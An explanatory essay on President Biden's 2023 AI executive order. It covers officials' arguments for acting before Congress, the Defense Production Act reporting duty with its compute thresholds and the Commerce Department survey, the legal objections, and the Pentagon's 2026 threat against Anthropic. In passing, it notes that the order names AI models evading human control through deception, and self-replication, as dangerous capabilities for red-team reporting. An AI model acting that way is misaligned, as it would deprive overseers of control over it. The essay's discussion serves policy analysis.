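# The Biden administration's case for governing AI by executive order (Executive Order 14110, 2023)

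## Why the White House acted before Congress did

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It must rest on a power the president already has under the Constitution or a law passed by Congress. Because an order needs no vote in Congress, it is much quicker to make than a law. It is also much easier to undo, because a later president can revoke it.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence on October 30, 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, lists eight principles. AI should be safe and secure, the country should promote innovation and competition, and workers should share in the gains. AI policy should advance civil rights, protect consumers and guard privacy. The government should use AI responsibly, and the United States should lead other nations in handling the technology.

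The order gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. An administration official told reporters that the deadlines ran from 90 to 365 days, with safety and security work due first (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*, Associated Press). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write safety standards for AI tools, and the Commerce Department had to issue guidance on labeling AI-generated content. Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for the national defense, to make leading developers share safety test results with the government.

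Four officials made most of the public case for the order. Jeff Zients was the White House chief of staff. Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, oversaw national AI policy, according to his Tech Policy Press profile, *Bruce Reed*. Arati Prabhakar, an applied physicist who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was Biden's science adviser. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who worked on cybersecurity and AI, joined the White House in 2021 and became special adviser on AI in June 2023.

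### Congress in October 2023

Congress was "still in the early stages of debating AI safeguards" when Biden signed the order, Boak and O'Brien wrote. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had begun a series of forums that September, where senators heard from technology executives, civil rights leaders and others. The resulting policy roadmap did not appear until May 2024.

In September 2023, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which targeted deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). A broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, was introduced in November, after the order. It would require companies using AI in areas such as healthcare, housing and employment to give information to NIST. In June 2024, Klobuchar was still hoping to advance both bills, as Hendrix (2024) reported in *A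 Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar*.

Congress had been working on privacy legislation for longer, with little more success. A House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in 2022, but it expired without a floor vote. Two bills on children's safety and privacy online, the Kids Online Safety Act and an update to the 1998 children's privacy law, cleared a Senate committee in July 2023, but neither had reached a floor vote by the end of October.

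The White House said in July 2023 that it was drafting an executive order and would also pursue a bipartisan law. It did not present the order as a substitute for legislation, so its officials had to justify acting before Congress did.

### The reasons for not waiting

The officials cited the need for speed more than any other reason. Zients told the Associated Press for its October 30 report that Biden had instructed him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden wrote in the order's first section that the pace of progress in AI "compels the United States to lead in this moment". On June 19, 2024, Buchanan said on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024), a forum for officials and AI experts, that at typical government speed "we're gonna be left in the dust".

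Some of the urgency came from Biden himself. Reed told the Associated Press that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog and learning that software could clone a voice from three seconds of audio. This helps to explain why AI became a top priority for him, but not why he chose to act by executive order.

The argument from speed best explains why the White House acted first. Biden signed the order a little over three months after the White House announced that it was drafting one, while the European Union had by then spent more than two years on its AI law. An order also let him set deadlines for agencies, and Buchanan said in June 2024 that they had met every one so far. But a president can move this quickly only by using powers that already exist. An order cannot give an agency legal authority it lacks, however urgent the problem.

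Another reason Buchanan worried about pace was that modern AI came from private companies. The government had funded the development of nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the early internet, so officials understood those technologies and could shape them. In *International AI Policy* (2024), a public conversation held that December at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he said of AI that "we have very little control over what companies put out". This is a good reason for the government to learn early what the companies are building, but it favors an executive order only if an existing statute already lets the president demand that information.

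Biden believed that the government had been late to address the risks of social media and that young people's mental health had suffered as a result. Zients applied that lesson to AI in a July 2023 interview with Axios (*Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*), saying "we've got to move fast — we cannot chase this technology."

This is a weak argument for an executive order in particular, because members of Congress told the same story to argue for legislation. At a White House event in June 2024, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Don Beyer both warned against repeating the failure to regulate social media, and Beyer also called for meaningful legislation on AI. The lesson they took from social media was that somebody should act early, which favors the president only because he was the one who could act in October 2023.

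Much of what people feared from AI, such as a landlord using software to discriminate, was already illegal. Buchanan said in the June 2024 podcast that AI "is not a get-out-of-jail-free card". Biden had already written in the order that using a new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations".

The administration's best argument for using an executive order was probably one that officials rarely spelled out: if existing law already covers conduct involving AI, Congress need not pass anything, and the president's job is to tell agencies to enforce that law. This argument is weaker for the independent regulatory agencies, which the order's definition of "agency" leaves out. They include the Federal Trade Commission, which does much of the government's consumer protection work. Biden could encourage these agencies to act on AI, but his instructions did not bind them.

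The order followed voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called chief executives to the White House in May 2023 to discuss them, and on July 21 the administration announced commitments by seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By June 2024, the number of companies had reached 15, according to Buchanan.

Buchanan said the companies had agreed to put their systems through independent red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find flaws or dangerous abilities, before releasing them to the public. The tests would look for security threats and for harms such as bias and discrimination. The companies also agreed to publish reports on their systems. Buchanan pointed out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published long accounts of their testing with major releases, so that anyone could hold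 them to their commitments. His host was doubtful, remarking that people do not even read their privacy settings.

No official claimed that promises were enough. Reed told Axios on the day of the announcement, "We know that government's going to have to do a lot more." Prabhakar gave the clearest explanation in an August 2023 interview, published by Fortune as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming*. However good a company's intentions, she said, market realities are "a constraint on how far these individual companies can go". A firm that spends months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, and a firm that breaks its promise faces no penalty.

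This argument strongly supports a binding duty but gives less support for imposing one by executive order. A president needs a statute to bind a private company, so the administration used the Defense Production Act. Zients himself said in July 2023 that making the actions "enduring" would take legislation, which implies that the order could only be a step between a promise and a law.

The most common objection to any AI rule was that it would slow American companies down and let China catch up. At a conference in Utah in July 2023, Prabhakar argued that safety rules could help progress. Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages* quotes her as saying that regulation is "sort of like having brakes on a car", because a driver who can stop is able to go faster. She also compared AI with medicine. Before clinical trials, a seller could offer a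 powder that might cure or kill the buyer. Trials are imperfect, but they tell doctors enough to use drugs with some confidence.

Buchanan argued that safety and opportunity need not conflict, and his preferred example was the railroads. Early trains crashed often, and people were reluctant to ride them. In March 2025, a few weeks after leaving office, he said in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that this changed with air brakes, standard track widths, and signals that warned one train of another on the same stretch of line. Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, offered the counterexample of nuclear power, where a few frightening accidents, most with low death tolls, led to rules so heavy that the industry's supporters believe they strangled it. Buchanan accepted that regulators can overreach.

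That modest claim seems right, but it does not justify acting by executive order. The historical examples even favor Congress, which required power brakes on interstate trains in the Safety Appliance Act of 1893 and, in 1962, required drug companies to prove their products effective. The two advisers' positions also conflict somewhat. Prabhakar was defending regulation, while Buchanan told his CSIS audience that the administration had made "no AI regulation rules of the road" and had relied on standards and a light touch. If Buchanan was right, the order did little to test whether regulation speeds up progress.

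By the time Biden signed the order, the European Union was finishing its AI law and China had already issued some rules. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was to host an AI safety summit later that week, and Harris was due to attend. Biden wrote in the order that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", and that it also meant building safeguards and promoting them abroad. In June 2024, Prabhakar told Hendrix that every country was "racing to use AI in ways that really express their values", and that the United States had to "get on it" if it wanted its own values to count.

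The executive order gave Vice President Harris an American policy to take to Britain, and no bill in Congress could have been ready by then. This advantage shrinks over a longer period, because a foreign government deciding whether to follow the American approach has to consider whether the next president will keep it.

### What the officials have said since leaving office

On December 9, 2024, Buchanan predicted "far more continuity than not continuity" under Donald Trump, although he knew that the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* recounts.

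In the March 2025 interview with Klein, Buchanan defended the order largely by stressing how little it required. Apart from the sharing of safety test results, he said, the administration "did not put anything close to regulation in place". Some chief executives had estimated that meeting that one requirement took a single day of staff time. He also denied that the big companies had wanted the requirement to shut out rivals. He said they had not known it was coming, and not all of them were pleased.

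Klein was frustrated that the administration had, in his view, done so little about a technology Buchanan believed was so momentous. Buchanan replied, in a passage that readers discussed online under the title *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, that officials need "some understanding" of what they are doing before they act. He said the administration had been "building a foundation" for systems that would arrive after it left. It had set up bodies such as the AI Safety Institute, a NIST group that studies how to test advanced models, so that the next team could decide how much regulation to impose.

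In 2023, officials argued that the government had to keep up with the technology. In 2025, Buchanan defended the order on different grounds, saying it had given the government knowledge and staff for future decisions. That is a reasonable defense of a cautious policy. A president can often get knowledge and staff without a new law, but they last only if the next president wants them.

By late 2025, Buchanan gave the order less emphasis. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he was proudest of the controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which the administration had put in place before ChatGPT appeared. He singled out hiring from his later work on domestic policy, saying the government took on "probably more than a thousand people" in 2023 and 2024 to build up its AI capacity.

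Prabhakar has since criticized federal inaction. She spoke to Fast Company in November 2025, when Trump was preparing to block state AI laws. According to the summary of Fast Company's *'Huge red flag'*, she said the federal government had not taken "even the minimal actions" to protect children, despite broad support in both parties. She added that stopping the states from acting while opposing every federal step "just makes no sense whatsoever".

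Reed's work now centers on preventing the kind of harm to children that Biden regretted from the social media years, though he does this through ratings and research. He joined Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, in March 2025, and leads its new institute on AI safety for young people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*.

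Buchanan has turned to Congress. In May 2026 he and Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, wrote in *The New York Times* that the country still had no strong plan against AI's dangers and that "Washington lacks urgency". Their article, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (2026), described steps both parties could support. The Week's *AI*, a digest of press commentary, reported that they thought Congress could take some of these steps immediately. Their proposals included tighter controls on chip exports and mandatory safety audits for the most advanced models, according to a summary by AI Law Wiki (2026). The audits would go well beyond the 2023 order, which required companies to tell the government about their tests but did not require them to let an outsider check those tests.

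## How the order required AI developers to report to the government

Section 4.2 of the order used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to report on their largest models and computing clusters.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed *The Defense Production Act of 1950* in September of that year, in the first months of the Korean War. Four of its seven original titles, which covered matters such as requisitioning property and controlling wages and prices, had lapsed by mid-1953. The main powers that remain are in Titles I, III and VII.

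Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract that serves the national defense and to fill it before its other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president support production by offering loan guarantees and other incentives to companies that make goods the national defense is short of. In October 2026 the Trump administration said that funding under the Act would increase oil refining and lower fuel prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

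Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must help him enforce or administer the Act, and Congress specified that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no government agency already holds adequate data.

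The reporting requirement relied only on this Title VII power to collect information. Section 4.2 of the order cites the Defense Production Act as a whole, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that ran the requirement, later named section 705 of the Act as its authority. The requirement did not make any AI company put a government contract first, and it gave none of them money. Critics disputed whether a law about defense production could authorize even this reporting.

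A person who willfully refuses to provide the information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The fine is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, so the main pressure to comply came from the threat of prison and court orders.

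Section 705 also bars officials from publishing a company's information if the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalty as a company that refuses to report.

### Who had to report, and what

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The Secretary also had to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, meaning a large group of linked machines that can train AI.

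Under section 3 of the order, a dual-use foundation model must be trained on broad data, generally without humans labeling the examples. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and be useful in many settings. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

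Companies developing these models had to report their current and planned training activities. They also had to describe the physical security and cybersecurity measures they used to protect the training process from sophisticated attackers.

Developers also had to report who owned the model weights, who held them, and how they were protected. The weights are the model's trained parameters, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

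Finally, companies had to share the results of red-team tests and explain what they had done in response. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests.

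The owner of a computing cluster only had to report that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

The order called for reports to "the Federal Government", and the Bureau of Industry and Security collected them. The AI Safety Institute had no power to demand answers from developers, but in June 2024 Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that officials would base their questions on the Institute's testing guidance, which was due that July.

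### The thresholds

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what a model can do, which a company may not know until it has trained and tested the model. Biden therefore set interim thresholds based on computing power, which a company can calculate in advance. They would apply until the Commerce Secretary defined others.

A developer had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference, but a specialized biological model could plausibly be dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one.

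Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, which are the small pieces of text a model learns from, and then by six. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from its error. For a model with 10¹² parameters (one trillion) and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × 10¹² × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

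Trained on 15 trillion tokens, this model would reach 90 percent of the threshold. The developer would cross the threshold by using about 16.7 trillion tokens instead.

A computing cluster met the threshold if its machines were in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. About 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, would together reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training is slower because chips are sometimes idle while data reaches them, and at 40 percent of full speed it would take about 29 days.

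Section 4.2 relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign customers of American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The act lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared national emergency, and Biden used an emergency over cyberattacks that dated from 2015. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules making cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Under the interim test, the training had to meet both general thresholds, by using more than 10²⁶ operations and by taking place on a cluster of threshold size. The rules would also cover foreign resellers of American cloud services, which would have to check their customers' identities.

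### What Biden said the power would do

Biden described the requirement in much stronger terms at the signing ceremony. He said he would "make companies prove—prove—that their most powerful systems are safe" before anyone could use them (Biden administration, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). He compared this with using the Defense Production Act to mobilize the country for war or to develop COVID vaccines.

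Section 4.2 required AI developers to report to the government, but it did not create a licensing system like the one for new medicines, where the seller must satisfy a regulator before the product goes on sale. It set no safety standard for models and gave no official the power to block a release. A company could report alarming test results, release the model the next day and still comply fully with the section.

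Biden's next sentence was closer to the order's text but still overstated it. He said companies would have to tell the government about their large systems and share "rigorous independent test results". Section 4.2 covered the companies' own tests and did not require independent ones.

Buchanan gave a more accurate account in June 2024. He told the Washington AI Network that the order compelled companies to give the government much more detailed test information than they had promised to publish, but that it "doesn't limit what they can develop". He also acknowledged that the government could not make them release information to the public or require them to build more secure systems. He said that what the government could compel was "ultimately a congressional question".

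Yet he too overstated the requirement when he said companies had to provide their test information before releasing a system. Section 4.2 required reports "on an ongoing basis" and set no deadline tied to release. Companies had to report planned training, so officials would normally learn of a model before the public did, but they would not necessarily see its test results by then.

In December 2024, Buchanan went further at CSIS, calling the administration's approach to AI "non-regulatory" and counting the order as part of its light touch. He was right that the order put no limits on what a model could do, but it legally required companies to answer the government's questions, and they risked prosecution if they didn't. When he spoke, the Commerce Department was proposing to write that requirement into federal regulations.

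### What the Commerce Department did

The Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The survey went out on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent reporting system to follow the survey (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to email the bureau every quarter if it was training a model or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. An email due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15.

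The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any follow-up. A company with no further activity to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The proposal kept the main threshold for models but changed some of the others:

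| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

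The faster network speed requirement would have excluded some clusters. Dropping the single-data-center requirement could have brought in others, since companies can link machines in several buildings.

The bureau also proposed to count multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, even though chips often do both in one step. This matches the usual factor of six in the calculation above. If the bureau had counted each such step as one operation, the trillion-parameter model's total would have been 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold.

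The proposed questions went further than the order. Besides training, weights and red-team results, the bureau wanted "other information" about the safety and reliability of models or risks to national security. In its notice, the bureau attributed this category to section 4.2, but the order's list does not include it. Such a broad category would have helped officials ask about dangers nobody had foreseen in 2023, but it also made it harder for companies to know what they might have to disclose.

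The bureau estimated that the new survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies involved, and it put the number of companies above the thresholds at between zero and 15. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's time. According to Buchanan, some chief executives had estimated a single day, though they may have been thinking only of the first survey. Either estimate amounts to very little work for companies of this size.

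The public comment period on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024. The bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule before Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the quarterly reports probably never began.

### A threshold above almost every model

Officials knew that the threshold for models was high. Before the signing, an unnamed senior official told reporters that the testing requirements probably "will not catch any system currently on the market", according to IBJ's *Biden signs AI executive order, the most expansive regulatory attempt yet*. The official said the aim was to cover the next generation of models.

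As late as September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in a Federal Register notice that the minimum threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

A high threshold made sense if each generation of models used far more computing power than the last. Small companies would avoid the paperwork, and officials would learn about the most powerful models while developers were still planning them. The approach depended on training compute remaining a good predictor of what a model could do.

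Evidence from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, suggests that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations became a much poorer guide to a model's capabilities. In December 2026 the company's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, quotes the company as adding that many models used "considerably less", and notes that the figures include the stages of training that follow a model's initial learning from text. The bureau's proposed definition of training also included those stages, so the figures can fairly be compared with its threshold.

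The order's threshold would therefore have missed many capable models, though perhaps not the strongest. Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its 2026 models, and someone replying to the forum post pointed out that the company's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The trillion-parameter model in the example above would exceed that threshold by a factor of nine. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based on 10²⁶ operations alone could fail to cover capable models, because many recent gains had come from better algorithms. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That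 makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly affect rivals.

Biden's order told the Commerce Secretary to update the reporting thresholds "as needed on a regular basis", so the department could have lowered them without a new order or a vote in Congress. In 2024, however, the bureau seemed to expect to raise them. It wrote that future updates might limit the number of additional companies that had to report as the technology spread.

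The cluster threshold offered a partial remedy. Under the proposed rule, a company that acquired a large enough cluster would have had to notify the bureau even if every model it trained stayed below 10²⁶ operations, and the bureau would then have asked about its dual-use models as well. But the cluster threshold applied to those who acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster, and a developer that rented its computing power from a cloud company could have argued that it had done none of these.

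## Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

The Defense Production Act probably allowed the government to survey AI companies about their largest models. The Commerce Department had a weaker legal basis for its proposals to make the reporting permanent and to ask open-ended questions about safety. No court ruled on either point before Trump revoked the order, so the answer depends on the statute's text.

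### The government's argument

The argument starts with the Act's definition of "national defense", which covers much more than weapons. Under section 702, it includes energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Homeland security includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks and make the country less vulnerable to them. Biden was concerned about AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and both dangers fit these definitions.

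In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that both parties have used the Act under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". But Congress wrote much of that broad definition into the law, so a court could not easily rule against Biden on that ground.

The government relied on section 705 for the power to survey AI companies. That section covers "industry studies" and lets the president demand whatever is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". The words "in his discretion" help the government because judges are usually reluctant to second-guess a choice that Congress has left to the president.

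The Commerce Department had used this power before. Bloomberg reported in 2011 that the department was making telecommunications companies list the foreign-made equipment in their networks because officials feared Chinese spying. The department adopted general regulations for such surveys in 2015, and in September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding the AI reporting requirement to them.

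Finally, the government had to connect AI developers to the defense industry. The Act's definition of "industrial resources" includes the services, processes and technologies that a modern defense industry needs. The bureau pointed out that cybersecurity firms and makers of military equipment and signals intelligence devices already used AI models.

The stated purpose of Section 4.2 of the order was to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which made safety part of maintaining supply. If the armed forces or a power company depend on a model, officials have good reason to ask whether it is reliable and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage it.

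The link to the Act is weaker for a test of whether a commercial chatbot could help someone make a weapon. The government could argue that preventing terrorism is part of the national defense. But section 705 covers information that helps to administer the Act, whose main powers are for buying, allocating and financing goods. The Act gives the president few obvious ways to make a dangerous product safer, so it is hard to say which of its programs the test results would have served.

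### The objection that the Act is about production

Critics argued that Congress wrote the Act to increase production, and that Biden was using it to supervise a technology. Several made this case at a House subcommittee hearing on March 21, 2024, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The subcommittee's Republican chairwoman, Nancy Mace, called Biden's use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal".

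The attorneys general of 20 states had written to the Commerce Secretary the month before. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted their complaint that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything".

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, gave the most detailed argument against using the Act. He said it dealt with threats to industry's ability to supply what the country needs for defense and disaster recovery. He saw no such threat because the United States led the world in AI, and he said section 4.2 would not increase production anyway. When Representative Tim Burchett asked what goods the order required companies to produce, Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

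Section 705 does not require the president to find a shortage first, or to show that his questions will raise output. A study of whether an industry can support the national defense may conclude that the industry is able to do so. Mace also objected that the country was not at war, but the Act's statement of policy calls for assessing industry "under both peacetime and emergency conditions".

The government had already used the Act to extract information in its 2011 telecommunications survey, though Thierer and Chilson told Burchett that they knew of no case in which it had done so. The Commerce Department still surveys industry. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations to find out what was holding back 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America.

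That survey concerns production, as the critics say the Act should. Chilson had a stronger argument when he said the government had never used the Act for a regulatory purpose like making AI safer. The telecommunications survey came closest to such a use because it dealt with the security of commercial networks.

Section 4.2 did not require outside testing or permission, but some critics argued as if it did. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said developers would have to "submit to government-run red teaming" and warned of a "seek permission first approach". Biden probably encouraged this misunderstanding by claiming that he would make companies prove their systems were safe.

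Mace raised a more practical worry, that the Commerce Department might not be able to protect the secrets it would collect from the leading AI companies. Hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the reports could become a target list for foreign adversaries. The Act's penalties for officials who leak company secrets would not stop a hacker. This is a serious argument against collecting the information, but it does not make the collection illegal.

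### One survey or a permanent duty

A survey normally ends when companies answer it, but the order's reporting requirement and the bureau's proposed quarterly notices had no fixed end date. Mace complained that AI was not a temporary emergency, so the new powers had "no logical sunset".

The text of the Defense Production Act can be used to argue for or against a permanent reporting duty. Section 705 lets the president require reports and record-keeping, which suggests more than a single questionnaire. Under the Act's policy statement, agencies responsible for defense purchasing "should continuously assess" what industry can produce. But officials must first define the "scope and purpose" of an inquiry, and that requirement fits an investigation of a particular question better than a permanent duty.

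The bureau's January 2024 survey was therefore easier to defend than the permanent system. The bureau had a reasonable case for repeating its questions, since a developer can train a new model within months, making its last answers useless. It would have had more trouble defending its request for "other information" about safety, because such an open category does little to define an inquiry's scope.

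Mace asked the witnesses whether a future president could use the same reasoning to demand plans and data from companies working on any emerging technology. Thierer said yes, and Chilson said the order offered "no limiting principle". The Act does limit the president, who can only ask for information and must connect his questions to the national defense. But the Act defines national defense so broadly that this second requirement would exclude few important technologies.

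### Whether Congress's caution mattered

Mace said Congress was going slowly on purpose because lawmakers were only beginning to understand how AI could help or harm people, and existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection already applied to it. She said Congress was taking a "measured first do no harm approach" and looking for gaps to fill. She had introduced a bill on pornographic deepfakes. Chilson counted 28 AI bills under consideration and said the Act did not empower the president to "skip ahead of Congress".

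Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thought this description was too generous. He said that the current Congress had passed 31 laws, about half of them to name post offices, and that none of the 28 AI bills was likely to pass. He argued that when one branch of government fails to act, it creates a vacuum that "almost demands the others act". Ayanna Pressley, another Democrat, said that Congress's slowness had forced the administration to act, and called the charge of overreach "absurd".

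Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, the witness invited by the Democrats, also said Biden had turned to the Act "in absence of congressional action". She said Congress could legislate if it wanted to set limits. She reminded the subcommittee that only some parts of the order depended on the Act, while much of the rest dealt with matters such as research, the workforce and the government's own use of AI.

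William Timmons, a Republican, agreed that Congress needed to act on AI but said its slowness "does not give the President the right to legislate for us". Connolly's argument explains why a president might want to act, but Timmons was right that a president does not legally gain a power because Congress is slow. The same reasoning weakens Chilson's point about the 28 bills. If section 705 already authorized the reports, Biden did not need Congress to approve them again, and a bill that has not passed cannot take that power away.

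### How a court might have decided

The leading case on a president's power to act without Congress is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do it. The Defense Production Act then let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers had not relied on that power and described its procedure as too cumbersome for the crisis.

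Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Where Congress has done neither, the president is in a "zone of twilight" and must rely largely on his own constitutional powers.

If section 705 covered the AI reports, Biden was in the strongest position Jackson described. Otherwise, he was probably in the "zone of twilight," because Congress had not voted on AI reporting. Truman's case was worse, since in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power to seize factories and decided against it. Even so, Biden would have struggled without the statute, because the Constitution gives a president no general power to make private companies answer questions under threat of prison.

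A company could also have challenged the order under the major questions doctrine. Under this rule, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it can decide matters of vast economic and political importance. Judges are especially suspicious when an agency claims a new power under an old law. Biden was applying a 1950 statute to a technology its drafters could not have foreseen, while Congress was debating what to do about AI.

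But the doctrine concerns what the government is trying to do, and under section 4.2 the government was only asking for information. The bureau itself estimated that the burden was small, and section 705 clearly authorizes the government to collect some kind of information. A court would probably have upheld the basic survey. A demand for every safety test a company had run would have been a closer case, particularly after June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

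No AI company appears to have sued. For most developers, answering the government's questions was safer than starting a public fight over them. The first survey took little work, and the largest developers had already promised to publish some of the same information. Section 707 of the Act also protects a company from damages or penalties for following a rule, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

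### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Act against an AI company much more forcefully. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its Claude model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

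Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the president make companies accept and fill defense contracts. He called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII. A company that receives a Title VII survey has to answer questions, but it still decides what to build and whom to sell it to. Title I lets the government make some of those decisions.

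He argued that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the Act did not cover AI at all, because Biden had already applied it to AI developers. But he said the government would still have to justify each demand under Title I, and that Biden's request for information did not establish that a president could dictate the terms of a sale.

The strength of the government's case would depend on what it wanted. It could fairly easily demand to be served before other customers, which is how agencies normally use Title I. A demand for Claude without the contractual limits would be harder to judge. The Pentagon could argue it wanted the same model on different terms, while Anthropic could argue it sold no such product to anyone. Commerce Department regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

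The government's weakest case would be for making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions. Rozenshtein compared this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one federal magistrate judge refused to order. The FBI relied on a more general law, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position. But forced retraining looks much more like a demand for a new product, and could also violate the First Amendment if courts treat training a model as expression. Rozenshtein added that the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court had just used against Trump's emergency tariffs, would make judges wary of the broadest demands.

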